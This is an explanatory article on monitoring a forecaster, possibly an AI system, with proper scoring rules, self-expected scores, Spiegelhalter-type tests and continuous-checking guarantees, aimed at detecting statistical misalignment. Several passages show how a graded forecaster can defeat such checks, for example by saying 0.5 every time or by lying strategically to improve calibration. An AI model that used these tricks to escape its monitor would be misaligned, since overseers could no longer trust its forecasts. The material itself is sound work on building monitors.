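# Monitoring a forecaster online with proper scoring rules, and when the monitor can conclude that the forecaster is misaligned

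## Forecasts, outcomes and proper scoring rules

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a machine fails on its next cycle. A single outcome can hardly refute such a forecast, because a wet day and a dry day are both compatible with a 70% chance of rain, but a long run of outcomes can be strong evidence against a forecaster. The standard tool for assessing that evidence is a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a loss to each forecast based on the outcome. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, adds up the losses as outcomes come in and judges whether the record still fits the claim that the stated probabilities are correct. The calculation is the same whether the forecaster is a person, a statistical model or an AI system.

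The practice comes from meteorology. Weather services had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, attributed part of the trouble to "hedging". Forecasters were predicting something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out what the grading formula rewarded than to analyse the weather. Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and that the service grade those probabilities by squared error. Colleagues at the US Weather Bureau tried this on rain and snow forecasts for six-hour periods.

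Statisticians later studied forecasting as a sequential task. Dawid (1982) points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a weather forecaster makes forecasts one after another, and each can draw on everything that has happened since the last. Dawid calls the resulting theory "prequential", which his tutorial *Prequential Analysis* explains as a contraction of "predictive sequential". More recently, computer scientists have taken up the same problem. Engineers prove safety properties of a system from a probabilistic model of it, so the proof is only as reliable as the model. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, therefore treat the model as a forecaster of the system's next state and check its predictions while the system runs.

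### The protocol

Let each outcome $y_t$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Round $t$ then runs in a fixed order.

1. The forecaster and the monitor know the history, meaning all earlier forecasts and outcomes. That history also fixes the true probability $q_t$ that the next outcome will be 1, though neither of them can see it.
2. The forecaster states a probability $p_t$, and the monitor records it.
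3. The outcome $y_t$ arrives. It is 1 with probability $q_t$.
4. The monitor computes the loss $S(p_t, y_t)$ and adds it to the record.

The forecast is recorded before the outcome so that the forecaster cannot revise it with hindsight. In turn, $q_t$ must be fixed before the forecast, a condition that Henzinger and colleagues state explicitly. A published warning of a bank run violates this condition if it sets off the run, because $q_t$ then depends on $p_t$.

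The monitor needs no access to the forecaster's reasoning. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, adopt the principle that any criterion for judging a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. Their example of a violation is a test that compares outcomes with the probabilities the forecaster would have given before any history existed. Two forecasting strategies can issue identical forecasts along the observed history and still differ in those initial probabilities, so the record alone doesn't determine the test's result. A running total of losses satisfies this principle because it uses only the pairs $(p_t, y_t)$.

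The forecaster is *misaligned*, in the statistical sense, when the stated probabilities $p_t$ differ from the true conditional probabilities $q_t$. Intent does not matter, so a forecaster with a faulty rain gauge and one who lies on purpose are equally misaligned if they state the same wrong numbers. Misalignment is also a matter of degree. Henzinger and colleagues, for example, call a model of a coin well aligned if the model's bias is close to the coin's real bias.

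Suppose rain follows a wet day with probability 0.8 and a dry day with probability 0.2. Half the days are wet in the long run, so a forecaster who says 0.5 every day matches the overall frequency of rain. But the forecaster is misaligned every day, because each forecast differs from the conditional probability of rain by 0.3.

### Proper scoring rules

If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected loss is

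$$\bar S(p,q) = q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if $\bar S(q,q) \le \bar S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, meaning that no other forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $p = q$. If $q is instead what the forecaster believes, the inequality means that the forecaster can't expect a lower loss by reporting anything else, so a proper rule gives it no reason to lie. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), John McCarthy was the first to state the condition clearly, in 1956.

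Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. The linear score, for example, sets the loss to the probability that the forecaster put on the wrong outcome, which is $1-p$ if the event happens and $p$ if it does not. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects to lose $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, but by reporting 1 they would expect to lose only 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find that the linear score also encourages exaggeration when the forecast is a probability density. A monitor that used this score would therefore reward overconfidence.

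Some other rules are proper but not strictly proper, which is nearly as bad for monitoring. The zero-one score, another of Gneiting and Raftery's examples, depends only on which outcome the forecaster rated more likely. As a loss, it is 0 if that outcome occurs, 1 if the other does, and one half for a forecast of exactly 0.5. When the true probability is 0.9, forecasts of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 all have an expected loss of 0.1. The honest forecast of 0.9 minimizes the expected loss, but so does 0.6, and the scores would not distinguish the two however much data the monitor collected.

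### The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

Three strictly proper scoring rules appear often in the literature. The table gives each one as a loss, and its value for a forecast of 0.9. In the last row, $r = \sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$.

| Score | Loss if $y=1$ | Loss if $y=0$ | Range | $p=0.9$, event happens | $p=0.9$, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
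| Logarithmic | $-\ln p$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ | 0 to infinity | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Spherical | $-p/r$ | $-(1-p)/r$ | −1 to 0 | −0.994 | −0.110 |

The first row is $(p-y)^2$ for the two outcomes. The spherical losses range from −1 (best) to 0 (worst). Adding a constant to a scoring rule, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which forecast is best, so anyone who prefers nonnegative losses can add 1.

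The three scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.018 to the Brier loss and 2.303 to the logarithmic loss. A forecast of 1 gives a Brier loss of 1 but an infinite logarithmic loss, and the running total then stays infinite. Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor only for bounded scores, and their two worked examples are the Brier and spherical scores.

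Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and Henzinger and colleagues follow him. The binary version above counts the error once. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a documentation page for the forecast-scoring software scoringrules, gives both versions and notes that they differ by a factor of 2. Sign conventions also differ. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while most recent work treats them as losses. All figures below are losses on the binary scale.

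### What the expected loss contains

For the Brier score the expected loss splits into two parts after a few lines of algebra:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar S(p,q) &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\
&= q - 2pq + p^2 \\
&= q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step adds and subtracts $q^2$. The first part, $q(1-q)$, depends only on the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The second part, $(p-q)^2$, is the forecaster's contribution, the squared distance between the stated and the true probability. It is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

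Every proper scoring rule with finite expected losses splits in the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel write the expected loss as

$$\bar S(p,q) = H(q) + d(p,q),$$

where the *entropy* $H(q) = \bar S(q,q)$ is the expected loss of a forecaster who states the true probability, and the *divergence* $d(p,q)$ is the extra loss from stating $p$ instead. The divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only at $p=q$. The next table gives both terms for the three scores, then works them out for a forecaster who says 0.9 when the truth is 0.7.

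| Score | Entropy $H(q)$ | Divergence $d(p,q)$ | Entropy + divergence at $q=0.7$, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $q(1-q)$ | $(p-q)^2$ | 0.210 + 0.040 = 0.250 |
| Logarithmic | $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ | $q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ | 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765 |
| Spherical | $-\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$ | $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}-\frac{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$ | −0.762 + 0.033 = −0.729 |

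The logarithmic row contains two quantities familiar from information theory, Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A picture explains why the split is so general. Fix the forecast $p$ and let the true probability $q$ vary. The expected loss $qS(p,1) + (1-q)S(p,0)$ is then a straight line in $q$. At $q=p$ the line touches the entropy curve $H$, since there the forecast is correct. Everywhere else propriety keeps the line on or above the curve. So the line is a tangent to $H$ at $p$, the curve has to be concave, and the divergence is the vertical gap between tangent and curve. The construction also runs backwards: any smooth concave curve $H$ on the interval from 0 to 1 yields a proper scoring rule, with

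$$S(p,1) = H(p) + (1-p)H'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = H(p) - pH'(p).$$

Substituting $H(p) = p(1-p)$ gives $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, the Brier score. Choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing the curve $H$, and the rule penalizes a small misstatement most where the curve bends most sharply.

### Why a raw average proves nothing

As the split shows, the average loss combines the difficulty of the events with the forecaster's errors, and the contribution from difficulty can easily be much larger than the contribution from errors. The average loss alone therefore doesn't show how good the forecaster is.

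A forecaster can have a lower Brier loss than another and still make worse forecasts, if the two forecast different events. A forecaster who says 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is forecasting perfectly, but the Brier loss is 0.25 on every toss, heads or tails. A forecaster who says 0.80 for events whose true probability is 0.99 is wrong by 19 percentage points every time, but the expected loss is $0.0099 + 0.0361 = 0.046$, less than a fifth of the perfect forecaster's. Forecasters of different quality can also have the same expected loss. The forecaster in the second table, who says 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, the same as the perfect forecaster's.

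Meteorologists constantly face this problem because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly hold that average scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A common remedy is a skill score, which measures the fraction of a reference forecaster's loss that the forecaster has removed. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts had an average loss of 0.095, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have given an average loss of 0.21, so the forecaster removed about 55% of the reference loss. However, dividing by the reference loss generally makes the score improper, so a forecaster graded on skill can gain by hedging, although the gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

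A good skill score still does not show alignment. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a further decomposition, standard in meteorology, that compares the forecaster with the overall frequency of the event. The expected score equals an uncertainty term (the entropy of that frequency), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, the ability to tell likelier occasions from less likely ones. In Brier's example the uncertainty term is 0.21, so discrimination must have outweighed miscalibration by about 0.115. The average score would be the same if discrimination were 0.115 and miscalibration zero, or if discrimination were 0.165 and miscalibration 0.05. A forecaster can separate wet days from dry ones very well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Brier found an example in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities rose with the observed frequency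 of rain, but he concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale.

The same caution applies to Henzinger and colleagues' alignment score, which for their basic monitor is the average expected loss. This score includes the entropy, so a perfect model of a fair coin gets 0.25 (0.5 on their scale) and a perfect model of a deterministic system gets 0, though both are as well aligned as possible. They acknowledge that a single value may not be very informative without a reference point, and they add a second monitor that tracks the difference in score between two models.

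The average loss also varies by chance. Ten correct forecasts of 0.9 have an expected average loss of 0.09, but the realised average is 0.01 if all ten events happen (probability about 35%) and at least 0.17 if two or more fail to happen (about 26%). Even a monitor that knew the correct expected loss would need a rule for how far the average may differ from it before raising an alarm. It would need a stricter condition for an alarm if it checked after every outcome.

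In practice the monitor does not know the true expected loss, because it never observes $q_t$, only one outcome drawn from it each round. But it does observe the forecast $p_t$. If $p_t$ were the true probability, the expected Brier loss would be $p_t(1-p_t)$. The monitor can compute this quantity, the forecaster's self-expected score, before the outcome arrives.

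## The score an honest forecaster should expect

A probability forecast implies how much loss the forecaster should expect. Someone who believes there is a 90% chance of rain, and reports 90%, should expect an average Brier loss of 0.09. If the losses over a thousand such days average 0.17, that record is extremely unlikely under the forecaster's own probabilities.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a forecaster who gives medians for many unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the population of the USSR. Each true figure should exceed its median with probability one half, but the forecaster then learns that 80% of them do. With 100 independent quantities, the forecaster's own probability that 80 or more exceed their medians is below one in a billion. Dawid remarks that it might seem appropriate to apply the logic of significance testing and reject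 the basis for the assessments. A monitor can apply the same logic to scores.

### The self-expected score

Under any proper scoring rule, the self-expected score is $H(p_t)$, the entropy evaluated at the stated probability instead of the unknown true one. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 have self-expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.16, which average 0.163 whatever the three outcomes are.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes this quantity as a benchmark and calls it the "subjective expected score". Its main advantage is that it adjusts for difficulty. A forecaster who answers only easy questions gets a low loss, but also states extreme probabilities and so has a low self-expected score.

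The post's invented oracle of Delphi advertises a Brier score of 0.085, and the post infers that the oracle must have had fairly easy questions. If every question had the same true probability, even a perfect forecaster would need that probability to be at least 90.6% or at most 9.4% to expect a score that low. If the probabilities differ, a perfect forecaster could also expect 0.085 on a mixture of 66 certainties and 34 fair coin tosses.

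### The excess loss on one outcome

Call the loss minus the self-expected score the *excess*. For the Brier score it has a simple form. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, $y^2 = y$, and therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
(p-y)^2 - p(1-p) &= y - 2py + p^2 - p + p^2 \\
&= (y-p) - 2p(y-p) \\
&= (1-2p)(y-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor $y-p$ is the forecast error. The factor $1-2p$ is a weight that depends only on the forecast, so it is fixed before the outcome arrives. If $p_t$ is the true conditional probability, the error $y_t-p_t$ averages zero given everything that happened before, and multiplying it by the weight does not change that. The excess therefore has no tendency to rise or fall.

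The running average loss must then stay near the average self-expected score, and we can use the identity to calculate how near. When the forecast is correct, the excess on one outcome has variance $(1-2p)^2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/16. Even if the outcomes are dependent, excesses on different rounds are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero whatever the earlier ones were. Their variances therefore add, so the average excess over $n$ outcomes has a standard deviation of at most $1/(4\sqrt n)$, which is 0.025 after 100 outcomes and 0.0025 after 10,000.

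Every binary scoring rule with finite losses gives the same structure. Define the weight $w(p) = S(p,1) - S(p,0)$, the difference between the loss if the event happens and the loss if it does not. Then

$$S(p,y) = S(p,0) + y\,w(p), \qquad H(p) = S(p,0) + p\,w(p),$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$S(p,y) - H(p) = w(p)\,(y-p).$$

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives the corresponding identity for forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. The weights for the three scores introduced earlier are as follows.

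| Score | Weight $w(p)$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $1-2p$ | 0 | −0.400 | −0.800 |
| Logarithmic | $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ | 0 | −0.847 | −2.197 |
| Spherical | $\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$ | 0 | −0.525 | −0.883 |

All three weights are positive below 0.5 and negative above it. The logarithmic weight is unbounded near 0 and 1, while the other two stay between −1 and 1. This difference affects how soon a monitor can raise an alarm. Each weight is the slope of its rule's entropy curve, $w(p) = H'(p)$, which follows from how a scoring rule is constructed from that curve.

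### Why scoring better than expected is also a warning

When the true probability is $q$, the expected excess is $w(p)(q-p)$. It can have either sign. Suppose that the true probability is 0.8.

| Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Self-expected Brier score | Brier excess | Logarithmic excess | Spherical excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.21 | +0.20 | +0.424 | +0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
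| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.085 | −0.053 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 | +0.08 | +0.220 | +0.088 |

The forecaster who says 0.9 is overconfident, so on average they score 0.08 worse than their forecast implies. The forecaster who says 0.7 is underconfident and scores 0.04 better than their forecast implies, even though both forecasts are equally far from the true probability and have the same expected loss of 0.17. The test has to be two-sided, because a monitor that reacted only to unexpectedly high losses would never catch the underconfident forecaster.

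For a single event, the excess is on average negative when the forecast lies between 0.5 and the true probability, and positive when the forecast is more extreme than the true probability or on the opposite side of 0.5 from it.

Metaculus Journal simulated the effect over many questions. Each run had 1,000 questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there were 1,000 runs. To make a forecaster overconfident or underconfident, the simulation multiplied the log odds of the true probability, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, by a constant. A factor of 1.4 turns a true 0.8 into a forecast of 0.87, while a factor of 0.6 turns it into 0.70. Integrating over the same distribution gives these averages:

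| Factor on the log odds | Average Brier loss | Average self-expected score | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (underconfident) | 0.173 | 0.204 | −0.031 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 1.4 (overconfident) | 0.170 | 0.138 | +0.032 |

The distortion barely changes the loss but substantially changes the self-expected score, as the post reports. A small misstatement adds only its square to the expected Brier loss, but it shifts $p(1-p)$ in direct proportion to its size. Over 1,000 outcomes, an average excess of 0.03 is about four standard deviations from zero. The raw loss is within 0.007 of a perfect forecaster's, and the monitor wouldn't have that loss for comparison.

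When the forecaster in the simulation was overconfident or underconfident, the gaps were largest for easy questions, those with true probabilities above 5/6 or below 1/6, because the weights are largest near 0 and 1. With random noise in the log odds, the gaps tended to be largest for hard questions. The noise raised the actual loss somewhat more than it changed the self-expected score. Some of the noise also acted as overconfidence, so the simulation did not fully separate the two errors.

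### Forecasts of one half

All three weights are zero at $p=0.5$, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 has zero excess whatever the outcomes. The loss is always 0.25 under the Brier score, 0.693 under the logarithmic score and −0.707 under the spherical score, the same as the self-expected score in each case. More data cannot help the monitor, because the losses contain no information about the outcomes.

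Dawid's forecaster of medians is an extreme example. Each median is in effect a 0.5 forecast that the true figure will be higher. The record was almost impossible under the forecaster's own probabilities, yet the average Brier loss would be 0.25, exactly as expected. Counting how many figures exceeded their medians would reveal the problem at once.

The same weakness lets a forecaster manipulate the comparison. Although the Brier score is proper, the distance between the loss and the self-expected score is not. A forecaster graded on keeping that distance small can guarantee a perfect result by saying 0.5 every time, without looking at the question, as Metaculus Journal acknowledges. If a question has several possible answers, giving them equal probabilities has the same effect. *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), a blog post about detecting cheating at chess, gives a formula for the excess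 of the loss over the self-expected score. On Brier's original scale, which sums squared errors over the possible outcomes, the excess is $2(\sum_i p_i^2 - p_r)$, where $r$ is the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster gives $k$ outcomes equal probabilities, both terms inside the bracket are $1/k$, so the excess is always zero.

The problem at 0.5 arises because the usual scores are symmetric, not because they are proper. They treat an event and its opposite alike, so their entropy curves peak at 0.5, where the slope is zero. Adding $y$ to the Brier loss breaks the symmetry. The new rule $(p-y)^2+y$ is still strictly proper because the forecaster can't influence $y$, but its weight is $2(1-p)$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and zero only at $p=1$.

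### Calibration and informativeness

The excess also does not measure how informative the forecasts are. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are *calibrated*, because among the days with the same forecast, the long-run frequency of rain matches that forecast. But the first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 1/4.

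To separate the two qualities, Foster and Hart sort the days into bins, with all days that share a forecast $x$ in one bin. Let $\bar y(x)$ be the frequency of rain in that bin. The average Brier loss then splits exactly into two parts, the second of which combines the uncertainty and discrimination terms of the earlier decomposition:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n (p_t-y_t)^2 = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \big(p_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \big(y_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{refinement score}}.$$

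The calibration score is zero if each forecast matches the frequency in its bin. The refinement score measures how mixed the bins are, and is zero if every bin contains only wet days or only dry days. It depends on how the forecaster groups the days, not on the probability attached to each group. *Proper Calibeating* extends this split between calibration and refinement to every proper scoring rule.

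Foster and Hart also mention a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Adding each forecaster's self-expected score shows how a monitor would treat all three.

| Forecast on odd and even days | Brier loss | Calibration score | Refinement score | Self-expected score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1875 | −0.125 |
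| 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A monitor that watches the excess would raise an alarm over the 75/25 forecaster but not over the one who always says 50%, even though the 75/25 forecaster has a quarter of the loss and separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. The alarm would be correct, but the other forecaster is misaligned too, and by more. Past weather determines whether it will rain tomorrow, so the 75/25 forecasts are off by 25 percentage points every day and the 50% forecasts are off by 50.

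Grouping the excess by bins explains the result. If $n_x$ is the number of days with forecast $x$, the average excess is

$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\,w(x)\,\big(\bar y(x)-x\big).$$

The formula contains the calibration errors $\bar y(x)-x$ but no refinement score, because subtracting the self-expected score removes the effects of both the difficulty of the events and the forecaster's skill at telling them apart. The calibration score squares the calibration errors, but this formula keeps their signs, so errors in different bins can cancel. A miscalibrated forecaster can therefore have zero excess, as a calibrated forecaster always does.

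Calibration by itself is weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 how to generate forecasts, without any meteorological knowledge, that are guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart cite this result and conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

A forecaster can even improve its calibration by lying. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which outcomes come in blocks of three, with each block containing a fair coin toss, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and usually shows a small calibration error because the tosses don't come up exactly half 1s. A strategic forecaster removes this error by also saying 0.5 for the certain 0 after a toss of 1, and for the certain 1 after a toss of 0. Exactly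 half of the outcomes it forecasts at 0.5 are then 1s.

The trick shows up in the total Brier loss, which doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 per block, but not in the excess, which is zero for both forecasters. So the total loss still helps to show whether a forecaster is useful, provided there is a benchmark such as a second forecaster scored on the same outcomes.

### Spiegelhalter's test

Spiegelhalter turned the comparison between the actual and expected Brier scores into a significance test in 1986, in work on medical prognosis and clinical trials. The null hypothesis is that every forecast equals the true probability. The test divides the total excess by its standard deviation under that hypothesis:

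$$Z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^n (1-2p_t)(y_t-p_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^n (1-2p_t)^2\,p_t(1-p_t)}}.$$

If the forecasts are correct and the record is long enough, $Z$ is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside $\pm 1.96$ about 5% of the time.

Ten forecasts of 0.9 give $Z=-1.05$ if all ten events happen and $Z=+1.05$ if only eight happen. Neither value is unusual. If the forecaster gave 0.9 for 1,000 events whose true probability was 0.8, $Z$ would be about 10.5.

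The statistics package Stata implements the test in its *brier* command, and the manual has an example with a local pundit's forecasts for 20 basketball games. The pundit's Brier score was 0.1828. The self-expected score, calculated from the published mean and variance of the forecasts, was 0.2057. The pundit did better than expected by 0.023, and $Z$ was −0.63, well within the range of chance. Stata's $p$-value of 0.7369 is the probability of a larger $Z$, so it can be small only for a forecaster who does worse than expected. The two-sided value is about 0.53.

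Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, give real examples of both positive and negative $Z$. They forecast whether repeated scientific experiments would reach statistical significance. One simple model, which took each original result at face value, predicted about 55 significant results among 73 psychology replications, but there were only 24. The model's Brier score was 0.394, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 every time, and $Z$ was 10.0.

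In a set of 21 social science replications, a prediction market had a Brier score of 0.114, and $Z$ was −2.0 with a two-sided $p$-value of 0.044. Every experiment that replicated had a higher market price than every one that did not, but the prices were less extreme than that success would justify. Stata's one-sided calculation would give a $p$-value of about 0.98 and miss the discrepancy. The evidence for underconfidence is weak, as Pawel and Held say. The sample was small, and they ran the test on 18 combinations of method and data set, so one significant result at the 5% level would not be surprising.

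### Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid's test

Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, raise two objections to Spiegelhalter's test. One is that perfect prediction is an unrealistic benchmark. No forecaster is exactly right, so the test will almost always reject a forecaster with a long enough record, and the rejection shows little about how large the error is. For example, a forecaster who says 0.80 when the true probability is 0.79 has an expected excess of only 0.006, but the expected $Z$ is 2 after 6,400 outcomes and 5 after 40,000. A monitor can partly answer this objection by reporting the average excess alongside $Z$.

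They also object that the test implicitly assumes independent forecasts. In practice a forecaster learns from earlier outcomes, so today's forecast depends on yesterday's weather.

Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid dealt with this dependence in 1993. Their null hypothesis is that the outcomes come from the same joint probability distribution that the forecaster used to produce the forecasts. This means that each $p_t$ is the correct probability given the information that the forecaster had at the time. As Lai and colleagues present it, the test statistic is

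$$Z_\xi = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^n \xi_t\,(y_t-p_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^n \xi_t^2\,p_t(1-p_t)}}.$$

The monitor may choose any weight $\xi_t$ that depends only on information available before the outcome. Under the null hypothesis, the running sum in the numerator is then a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is its current value. A central limit theorem for martingales makes $Z_\xi$ approximately normal for large $n$. The theorem requires, broadly, that the variance in the denominator keeps growing and that no small group of outcomes dominates it.

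Spiegelhalter's statistic is the special case $\xi_t = 1-2p_t$, so under those conditions it remains valid when forecasts depend on the past. If every forecast is 0.5, its weights are all zero and the statistic becomes 0/0. Setting $\xi_t = w(p_t)$ gives the corresponding test for any other scoring rule.

This approach does not fully remove both limitations, although Lai and colleagues credit it with doing so. It removes the need for independence and requires only that forecasters use their own information correctly. But under the null hypothesis, every forecast must still be exactly right given that information, so a very long record will expose trivial errors.

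The choice of $\xi_t$ matters because different weights detect different errors. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* gives the simplest version, $\xi_t=1$, which compares the number of events with the sum of the forecasts. The basketball pundit expected 9.57 wins and there were 13, so $Z_\xi=1.69$, with a two-sided $p$-value of about 0.09. This is inconclusive, but more suspicious than Spiegelhalter's −0.63. The pundit tended to rate the team too low, and Spiegelhalter's statistic can miss much of that error. A surplus of wins raises the Brier excess when the forecast is below 0.5 and lowers it when the forecast is above 0.5, so the effects can cancel.

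The prediction market's prices, by contrast, implied 13.3 successful replications, and there were 13. So a simple count showed no problem, but the Brier weights gave some evidence of underconfidence.

The monitor can also set $\xi_t$ to 1 on selected occasions and 0 on all others. For example, Dawid selects the third day after two rainy days in a row, when the forecast is below 0.5. Such rules can catch a forecaster who always says 0.5. In the earlier example, where rain follows a wet day with probability 0.8, the monitor finds nothing wrong if it counts all days. But if it selects only the days after rain, it should see about 80 wet days in 100 where the forecaster expected 50, which gives $Z_\xi=6$.

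The monitor has to choose the rule before seeing the outcomes it will apply to, because a search through past data would find some subset that looks bad by chance. It must also choose $n$ in advance, because the normal approximation gives the probability that $|Z_\xi|$ exceeds 1.96 after a fixed number of outcomes. If the monitor recalculates $Z_\xi$ after every outcome, the probability that $|Z_\xi|$ exceeds 1.96 at some point is higher.

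## Keeping false alarms rare under continuous checking

The increase depends on how many times the monitor looks. If the forecaster is honest, the looks are equally spaced, and the record is long enough for the normal approximation to hold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 5% with one look, 8% with two, 14% with five and 19% with ten. This probability grows more slowly than the number of looks because each look reuses the earlier data, but it keeps growing as the monitor adds looks.

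In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) used simulated surveys to measure how often repeated checking causes false alarms. Respondents chose between political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate had an effect. A conventional 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, still found an effect at some point in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. A test designed for continuous checking did so in fewer than 5%.

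Most ordinary tests are certain to raise a false alarm eventually if the monitor keeps checking without limit, as Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*. Suppose the monitor checks after 100 outcomes, then after 10,000, then after a million, and so on. At each later check, 99% of the data are new, so the result hardly depends on the previous one. In a test at the 5% level, each check therefore adds a roughly independent 5% chance of a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, reports that the false alarm rate is severely inflated even within 10,000 observations.

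### Correct each time, or correct every time

A 95% guarantee can mean two different things for a monitor that issues a verdict after every outcome. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, define both for monitors that estimate how biased a system's decisions are, such as a bank's decisions on loans. Each verdict is an interval, and it is correct if it contains the true value. With an error probability $\delta$, the two requirements are:

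$$\text{pointwise soundness:}\quad P(\text{verdict } t \text{ is correct}) \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ for every } t,$$

$$\text{uniform soundness:}\quad P(\text{every verdict is correct}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a pointwise sound monitor may issue an average of 50 wrong verdicts over 1,000 outcomes. A uniformly sound monitor issues no wrong verdicts in at least 95% of runs, however long they last.

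Pointwise soundness does not imply uniform soundness. In the paper's example, a fair coin pays +1 or −1, so the true average is zero. After $t$ flips, the monitor reports the observed average plus or minus $\sqrt{(2/t)\ln(2/\delta)}$. Each interval contains zero with probability at least $1-\delta$, but with probability 1, some interval in an unlimited run misses it. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far a running sum strays. Measured in standard deviations, the sum's largest excursions grow roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}$, while the width of the intervals stays constant.

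One way to keep false alarms rare is to allow less error at each successive look. If the verdict after outcome $t$ is wrong with probability at most $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, the chance of any wrong verdict in the whole run is at most $\delta$. The fairness monitors use this method to reach uniform soundness. By their formulas, at $\delta=0.05$ the intervals are 2.2 times as wide after 1,000 outcomes as intervals built for a single look, and 2.9 times as wide after a million. Betting avoids the waste of adding up the error probabilities, which treats each look as a separate chance of error even though successive looks share nearly all their data.

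### The hypothesis under test

A false alarm is an alarm raised while the null hypothesis is true, so the hypothesis has to be exact. For a forecaster of binary outcomes it is

$$P(y_t = 1 \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,p_1,\dots,p_t) = p_t \quad\text{for every } t.$$

In words, given the history and the new forecast, each outcome has the stated probability.

A forecaster can satisfy this hypothesis even if she knows more than the monitor. Suppose a meteorologist has satellite images that the monitor never sees, and her forecasts are correct given those images. Among days that look alike to the monitor and on which she says 70%, the probability of rain is still 70%. But the forecaster who says 50% every day, although wet days tend to follow wet days, violates the hypothesis because she ignores a pattern in the record.

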